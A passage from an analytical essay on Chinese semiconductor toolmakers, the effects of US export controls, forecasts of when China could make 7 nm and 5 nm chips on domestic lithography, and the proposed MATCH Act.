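Some Chinese toolmakers are responding by buying others. In June 2026 Piotech announced plans to buy control of Wuxi Shangji, a company founded in 2021 that makes etch machines and the metal-coating machines Piotech lacks. Liu (2026) reports in *China chip toolmakers move to consolidate in self-reliance drive* that the Big Fund was Piotech's largest shareholder, with 16.5%. AMEC bought a maker of polishing machines the same month. It has developed 54 types of machine and wants more than 100 within five years, partly through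 acquisitions, a goal its chairman set out in China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026).

### Localization was already policy

Gregory Allen, also of CSIS, disputes that the controls caused the boom. In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, he traces the policy to a 2006 science plan and a detailed 2015 roadmap. The roadmap called for domestic companies to supply 50% of the equipment for 90 to 32 nm processes before 2020, and 30% for 20 to 14 nm before 2025. The 50% rule thus enforces, years after the deadline, a target that Beijing had set for older chips long before October 2022.

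Allen also collected data on research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers. Their spending grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. He suggests that growth may have slowed because the controls cut toolmakers off from American parts and expertise, or because Chinese fabs stockpiled foreign machines and temporarily bought fewer domestic ones. He does not claim that the data show which explanation is correct.

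AMEC's record supports him. Its sales have grown by more than 35% a year on average since 2012, so its 35% growth in early 2026 was not an acceleration. But a company needs far more new orders each year to keep growing at the same rate, and AMEC might have slowed down without the controls.

In 2019, before any significant American control applied to it, YMTC had more than 800 people from its own staff and its suppliers' working full-time to remove American technology from its supply chain. Allen attributes this to fear of future controls after Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018. The timing undercuts the claim that the 2022 rules started the search for domestic machines, but Allen's explanation supports the broader claim that American restrictions, including the threat of them, did.

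### What the econometric studies found

The best evidence that export controls can stimulate domestic suppliers comes from a 2007 US restriction on goods with military uses. The US government had planned to control 77 product categories but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

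Firms that lost access increased their research spending by 49%, but the increase was not statistically significant in a check that matched similar firms. Domestic suppliers of the controlled products increased their related patent applications by 361%, but from such a small base that the rise was only about 0.07 applications per supplier a year. The researchers identified suppliers from 2014 tax invoices, so some firms may be in the sample because they had innovated and won customers after 2007. The data end in 2013, and patents do not show whether a machine works in a fab.

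Unlike in 2007, other foreign suppliers made up for the lost American goods after 2022. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) uses monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024 to compare exports of controlled products to China with exports of other products and exports to other destinations. The controls raised equipment exports to China from countries other than the United States by an average of 66%, and from the European Union by 139%. They had no significant effect on American equipment exports.

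The surge in China's equipment imports is the strongest objection to the claim that its fabs had no choice but to buy Chinese tools. Many fabs could buy from Europe or Japan, and did, partly to get ahead of further restrictions. But trade statistics combine different kinds of machines, so a fab could have had no legal source for an advanced etch machine even as the country's total imports soared.

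Two studies of the Entity List give conflicting evidence. In an early draft of *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) found that when Washington listed a Chinese company, its Chinese suppliers' share prices rose relative to the market and its American suppliers' fell. The Chinese suppliers later earned higher profits. The argument that the controls created a market for Chinese tools relies on this mechanism, although the study's sample covers many industries.

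*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates that listing cut companies' revenue by 58% and employment by 33% on average, compared with similar unlisted firms. The study required three years of data after a listing, so it excludes the toolmakers listed in December 2024. Naura has so far avoided such a decline, with revenue up 30% in the first half of 2025. None of the four studies isolates the effect of the 2022 controls on Chinese toolmakers.

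### Separating the causes

The effect of the controls is clearest on lines like SMIC's 7 nm line, where they forbid the foreign machine and Beijing relaxes its 50% rule. A source told Reuters that the rule had also sped up Naura's etch work, but on an advanced line it could have done so only indirectly, through sales and experience gained elsewhere. On lines for older chips, the rule is the more direct cause. But if officials began telling chipmakers about the rule only in the months before Reuters' report, it cannot explain much of the growth before 2025.

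Demand for memory and AI chips accounts for part of the recent sales. Chinese toolmakers have record orders running into 2027, according to Li (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*. Chen (2026), in *China's chip equipment makers ramp up expansion*, cites AI investment and new memory capacity as sources of demand, along with the replacement of imports. A boom raises sales for both foreign and Chinese suppliers, so it does not by itself explain a higher Chinese share. But this boom has also caused a worldwide shortage of equipment, which Li reports is leading more Chinese companies to buy domestic machines. Delivery times may therefore explain some of the jump to 35%.

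The Big Fund's recent capital explains the least of Chinese toolmakers' growth, most of which came before the money arrived. The sums are also small next to AMEC's research spending, which was just over 2 billion yuan in the first six months of 2026. The 800 million yuan AMEC received from the fund in June would cover less than two and a half months of research at that rate, and the fund's two Phase III equipment deals with a known price would together cover less than four months. Earlier state support may have mattered more. According to CSIS, Naura alone received $1.3 billion in 2021, the year before the first broad controls.

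## The case that lithography and materials still hold China back

A wafer has to go through every production step, so the slowest step limits a fab's output. If the lithography machines already run around the clock, doubling the number of etch machines won't increase output. On this view, Naura and AMEC's gains have reduced China's need for Applied Materials and Lam but left it dependent on ASML for lithography and on Japanese companies for photoresist.

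Chinese toolmakers' progress varies widely by manufacturing step. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* cites figures from China's semiconductor industry association on fabs' purchases in 2025. The domestic share was above 40% in etch and deposition, 25% in measurement and 18% in lithography, where most of the machines were for older chips or packaging.

Even the 18% figure probably overstates Chinese companies' share, because it seems to count machines rather than their value. According to procurement data that Reuters cited in late 2025, state-affiliated buyers placed 421 orders for domestic lithography equipment that year, worth about 850 million yuan ($125 million). That is less than the price of two ASML immersion machines, which TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026) puts at nearly $90 million each. The average order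 was worth only about 2 million yuan, so many must have been for parts or simple equipment. ASML expects about €9 billion in revenue from China in 2026. If Chinese companies had 18% of the lithography market by value, their sales would be close to €2 billion. Public procurement data miss some purchases, but probably not enough to account for the difference.

Good etch and deposition machines can partly make up for weak lithography by allowing multipatterning and, in NAND, more stacked layers. But a fab still has to print the original lines, and for 7 nm chips it needs an immersion machine.

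### Photoresist

Chinese producers supply less than 1% of the photoresist for the two main kinds of DUV machine, which use light of 248 and 193 nanometres, according to the AI Futures Project. *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026) gives the same figure for immersion photoresist. A few Japanese chemical companies dominate the market for advanced photoresists (UBS, *APAC Chemicals*, 2023). Chinese companies have barely begun research on EUV photoresist.

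A fab can keep using a machine for years after the supplier stops selling it, but the fab needs more photoresist for every wafer it processes. A fab that used Chinese lithography machines with Japanese photoresist would therefore still depend on Japan's export decisions. Switching suppliers is also difficult, because fabs tune their exposure and etch steps to a particular photoresist. Japan's 2023 export controls covered equipment, so for now photoresist is more of a vulnerability than a limit on output.

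### Fewer and weaker AI chips

Lithography limits the number of AI chips China can make because 7 nm, its most advanced node in volume production, requires several exposures for some layers. ASML's best immersion machines expose 330 wafers an hour. If a layer needs three exposures, the same machine finishes at most 110. Each exposure also has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, and misalignment ruins chips. A single defect wastes more silicon on an AI chip than on most other chips because AI chips are large. To make more of them, Chinese fabs need more immersion machines, which they can import only to the extent the Dutch government allows.

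The quality of the chips depends on EUV. SMIC has been trying to make 5 nm chips without it, but apparently too few of them work for production to be viable. Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, started making 7 nm chips in 2018 and now makes 2 nm ones. Smaller transistors use less energy per calculation, and more of them fit on a chip. A Chinese company could compensate by using more 7 nm chips and more electricity, but making those extra chips would require more immersion machines.

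### The AI Futures Project's forecast

In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated when China would overcome each limit. It counts a limit as overcome when fabs use domestic machines commercially at large scale, making 7 nm chips in volume with immersion DUV or chips of 5 nm and below with EUV. A prototype or a few working chips would not count. ASML had EUV machines that could be called "pre-commercial" from 2006, but chipmakers did not use its EUV machines commercially until 2019.

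The forecast uses two methods, both based on ASML's history. One measures how long the global industry took to get from an early step to the milestone and adds that time to the date when China took a similar step. The first DUV research machine appeared in 1988, 30 years before TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. The gap is 27 years if measured from 1991, when ASML shipped its first 248-nanometre machine. SMEE sold its first such machine in 2011, which gives 2038.

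The other method matches China's best current machine to an old ASML model and adds the time ASML and its customers took to get from that model to 7 nm chips. The forecast treats Yuliangsheng's 28 nm prototype of 2025 as equal to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML released the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips, eight years later, in 2015. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018, 11 years after the 2007 machines.

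| Milestone | Method | Years needed | Chinese starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with DUV | Industry | 30 (1988 to 2018) | 2002, SMEE's founding | 2032 |
| 7 nm with DUV | Industry | 27 (1991 to 2018) | 2011, SMEE's first 248-nanometre machine | 2038 |
| 7 nm with DUV | Machine | 8 (2007 to 2015) | 2025, Yuliangsheng prototype | 2033 |
| 7 nm with DUV | Machine | 11 (2007 to 2018) | 2025, Yuliangsheng prototype | 2036 |
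| 5 nm with EUV | Industry | 23 (1997 to 2020) | 2015, "Made in China 2025" plan | 2038 |
| 5 nm with EUV | Industry | 23 (1997 to 2020) | 2021, Huawei's push into equipment | 2044 |
| 5 nm with EUV | Machine | 12 (2008 to 2020) | 2025, EUV prototype | 2037 |
| 5 nm with EUV | Machine | 14 (2006 to 2020) | 2025, EUV prototype | 2039 |

The midpoints are about 2035 for DUV and 2038 to 2041 for EUV. James's headline says China will complete its first viable 7 nm machine by 2038, but 2038 is the latest of the four DUV dates and refers to volume production of chips.

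The ranges are less certain than they look, because they are all based on one company's experience. They also depend on which dates the forecasters paired. Adding 27 years to 2002 would give 2029, and adding 30 to 2011 would give 2041. The industry method is also biased toward late dates, because chipmakers worked through many intermediate nodes between 1991 and 2018 and sold each one for years, whereas China can aim straight for 7 nm.

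### Reasons for earlier or later dates

The forecasters treat these dates as a starting point and list reasons to adjust them, but don't settle on a final date. Several reasons for an earlier date involve what China can learn from ASML. ASML tried liquid xenon as the fuel for its EUV light source before settling on tin droplets, and Chinese engineers can skip that step. They can also take apart the ASML machines they already own, hire former ASML employees and steal trade secrets. People in China's EUV project told Reuters that their prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML staff. AI could also speed up the work, especially writing the software, which runs to millions of lines in an EUV machine.

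China also has more money and a clearer goal. ASML's suppliers needed a business case before they invested, while Chinese suppliers have state backing. ASML had orders for tens of machines a year in its first years of EUV sales, and Chinese demand could exceed 100. A more speculative project, linked to Tsinghua University, would use a different light source, generating EUV light with a particle accelerator.

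Chinese fabs have avoided domestic lithography machines. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". ASML developed EUV with TSMC, Intel and Samsung, which also invested in the company. Chinese fabs have less experience than these companies and may struggle to tell whether a fault comes from the lithography machine or from another step. Export controls on other advanced machines also leave China with fewer places to test an EUV machine at 5 nm.

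Suppliers are another problem. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and an EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. Zeiss, which makes the machine's optics, and Trumpf, which makes its lasers, already led the world in their fields before EUV. Many of their Chinese counterparts grew out of university research and have little commercial experience.

Most of the factors that could speed China up would help it design a working machine, while those that could slow it down mainly affect the later work of making the machine reliable on real wafers. That work took ASML more than a decade for EUV, so the factors slowing China down probably deserve more weight. Of these, the fabs' reluctance to use domestic machines is the most likely to fade, because the 50% rule gives fabs a reason to try them.

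### The immersion machines from Shanghai

A month after the forecast, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai was producing immersion DUV machines and planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027 for SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. Potkin (2026) of Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which has taken over teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng. Her single source said the machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's.

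Aishengna was founded in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan, more than five times the known value of the Big Fund's Phase III equipment deals. Its only shareholders are Shanghai Electric Holding and a subsidiary of Shanghai International Trust, both state-owned. The most important known investment in Chinese lithography therefore came from Shanghai's state companies, and the Big Fund has no direct stake in it.

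Reports differ on whether the machines have been delivered. The Information expected deliveries later in 2026, but DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had already delivered the first five. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) reports that most of the parts are Chinese but some critical ones come from Japan, and that delays at local suppliers slowed production this year. The machine can print 28 nm features in one exposure. In principle it can reach 7 nm with multipatterning, but nobody has published its speed or alignment accuracy, which determine whether 7 nm production would be practical.

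Five machines is few compared with the 131 immersion systems ASML shipped in 2025. Even if Aishengna meets both targets, it will have built 25 by the end of 2027, while China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024.

"Mass production" here means production of machines, so it does not meet the forecast's milestone. The deliveries still matter because the forecasters regard fabs' use of domestic machines as one of the most valuable signs of progress. They had already taken into account Yuliangsheng's prototype and its target of mass production in 2027, and expected that machine to resemble ASML's NXT:1950i, which shipped in 2009. If Aishengna's machine is that good, it has arrived about a year early. The NXT:1980Di came six years after the NXT:1950i, and TSMC's 7 nm production came nine years after it. Counting those intervals from 2026 instead of 2027 would move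 the machine-based range from 2033–2036 to 2032–2035.

The news also fits the industry method better than it might appear. China took about 15 years, from 2011 to 2026, to go from its first 248-nanometre machine to its first immersion machine, compared with 13 years for ASML, which reached immersion in 2004.

In November 2026, SMEE exhibited new lithography machines and claimed that more than 90% of the key components in its wafer-processing models were domestic and that this equipment was moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). If true, the claim would ease the worry about suppliers. It is weaker evidence of progress on advanced machines, because a high domestic share is easier to reach in a simple machine. SMEE also has a poor record with advanced ones. It built a 90 nm prototype in 2011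 but has sold very few of the machines. An SMEE shareholder announced a 28 nm machine online in December 2023 and soon deleted the post. Two years later, SMEE won a government contract worth about 110 million yuan for a machine that prints features of 110 nm.

Analysts at the bank UBS are more optimistic about DUV than the AI Futures Project is. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* reports that they expect China to manufacture immersion DUV machines in high volume within two to five years, between 2028 and 2031. But this estimate covers only the production of the machines, which could all be used to make 28 nm chips. China could be producing them in high volume in 2030 and still not make 7 nm chips in volume on domestic machines until 2035.

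The UBS and AI Futures Project forecasts agree on EUV. UBS expects no viable Chinese alternative within a decade. Based on patents for light sources and lasers, its analysts place China where ASML was in 2004, about 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV machines. Counting 15 years from 2026 would give 2041, which is within the AI Futures Project's range. But patents are an indirect measure, and both forecasts rely on ASML's history, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent methods would be.

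### The EUV prototype

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a government project coordinated by Huawei had completed a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen early that year. The machine fills almost an entire factory floor and generates EUV light, but it had not produced a working chip by the time of the report. The builders used parts from old ASML machines and bought other parts second-hand through intermediaries. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them to learn how to copy them.

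China's EUV light sources still lag well behind ASML's. A stronger source exposes each wafer faster, and ASML's production machines deliver about 600 watts, while a group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100. Another team, led by the former ASML researcher Lin Nan, converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into EUV light, but a commercial machine needs about 5.5%.

The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. The Star's *China’s EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) describes the 2028 goal as the start of mass production, a far more ambitious target. It quotes Ahn Jin-ho, a materials scientist at Hanyang University in South Korea, who thinks China could demonstrate an EUV machine once but is unlikely to have one for high-volume manufacturing within a decade.

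Working chips in 2028 or 2030 would show that China was moving through the early stages at least as fast as ASML did. That would not refute the AI Futures Project's forecast, which already assumes that the prototype matches ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008.

### The argument for a wider ban

If lithography is the limit, foreign sales keep China's fabs growing. The House Select Committee found that Chinese buyers spent $38 billion on machines from the five leading toolmakers in 2024, about 39% of those companies' combined sales and 66% more than in 2022, the year of the first broad controls. Much of the equipment was for older chips, and fabs were stockpiling, so the total overstates how much the purchases helped advanced chipmaking. ASML has also become less dependent on China, which accounted for 41% of its system sales in 2024 and is expected to account for 20% in 2026.

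The committee wants to replace bans on particular companies with country-wide bans. A toolmaker that cannot sell to a listed fab can sell the same machine to an unlisted one. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports tighter controls, argues that Beijing uses front companies to exploit this, and that American toolmakers face tougher rules than their Dutch and Japanese rivals. Company-specific rules are especially hard to apply to immersion lithography, because a fab can use the same machine for 28 nm chips one month and 7 nm chips the next. A country-wide ban is easier to enforce, but it also restricts Chinese fabs that make only older chips.

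The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act), introduced in both chambers of the US Congress in April 2026, would combine country-wide prohibitions with restrictions on leading Chinese chipmakers. It would ban selling immersion DUV machines to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC, and servicing the machines they already own. Allies such as the Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to adopt matching rules. If they did not, the US Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*.

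The service ban could matter sooner than the sales ban. The ASML machines already in China print all of the country's advanced chips, and they need maintenance and spare parts. Chinese fabs have been preparing by using outside engineers and grey-market parts.

The MATCH Act is close to passing but is not yet law. Its supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July they planned to attach it along with two bills on AI chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach three export-control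 bills (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congress still has to pass the final text, which may differ from the April version.

### More customers for Chinese lithography

The Dutch government calls the MATCH Act's reach beyond American borders "unacceptable between partners". The Dutch parliament also warned Congress in a letter that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is meant to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, says that limiting sales would push Chinese rivals to build their own machines faster. ASML would lose revenue under the bill, but the argument does not rest on its interests alone, because export controls have already helped Naura and AMEC in this way. Lithography is also where Chinese toolmakers have most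 lacked customers willing to test their machines.

Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center, says in Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that American controls "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography". Aishengna was founded less than a year after the first broad controls, which fits her view. But the Chinese government has funded lithography since at least 2002, so the controls may have sped up an existing effort.

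A wider ban would give Aishengna few extra sales at first. It plans to build only 25 machines by the end of 2027, and the 50% rule already gives fabs a reason to buy them. For now the company lacks parts and a proven machine. The ban would help it more toward 2030, if it can build more machines by then and fabs such as Hua Hong and CXMT cannot buy from ASML instead. Until then, those fabs would have fewer machines and make fewer chips.

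If China will produce immersion machines in volume by 2028 to 2031 anyway, as UBS estimates, supporters of a ban can argue that it would be most useful now, while opponents can answer that it would gain only a few years and that ASML would permanently lose its Chinese customers. The AI Futures Project's later dates strengthen the supporters' case on AI chips. If domestic machines will not make 7 nm chips in volume until the 2030s, a ban could restrict China's supply for six years or more, unless the extra customers it gave Chinese toolmakers brought that date much closer.
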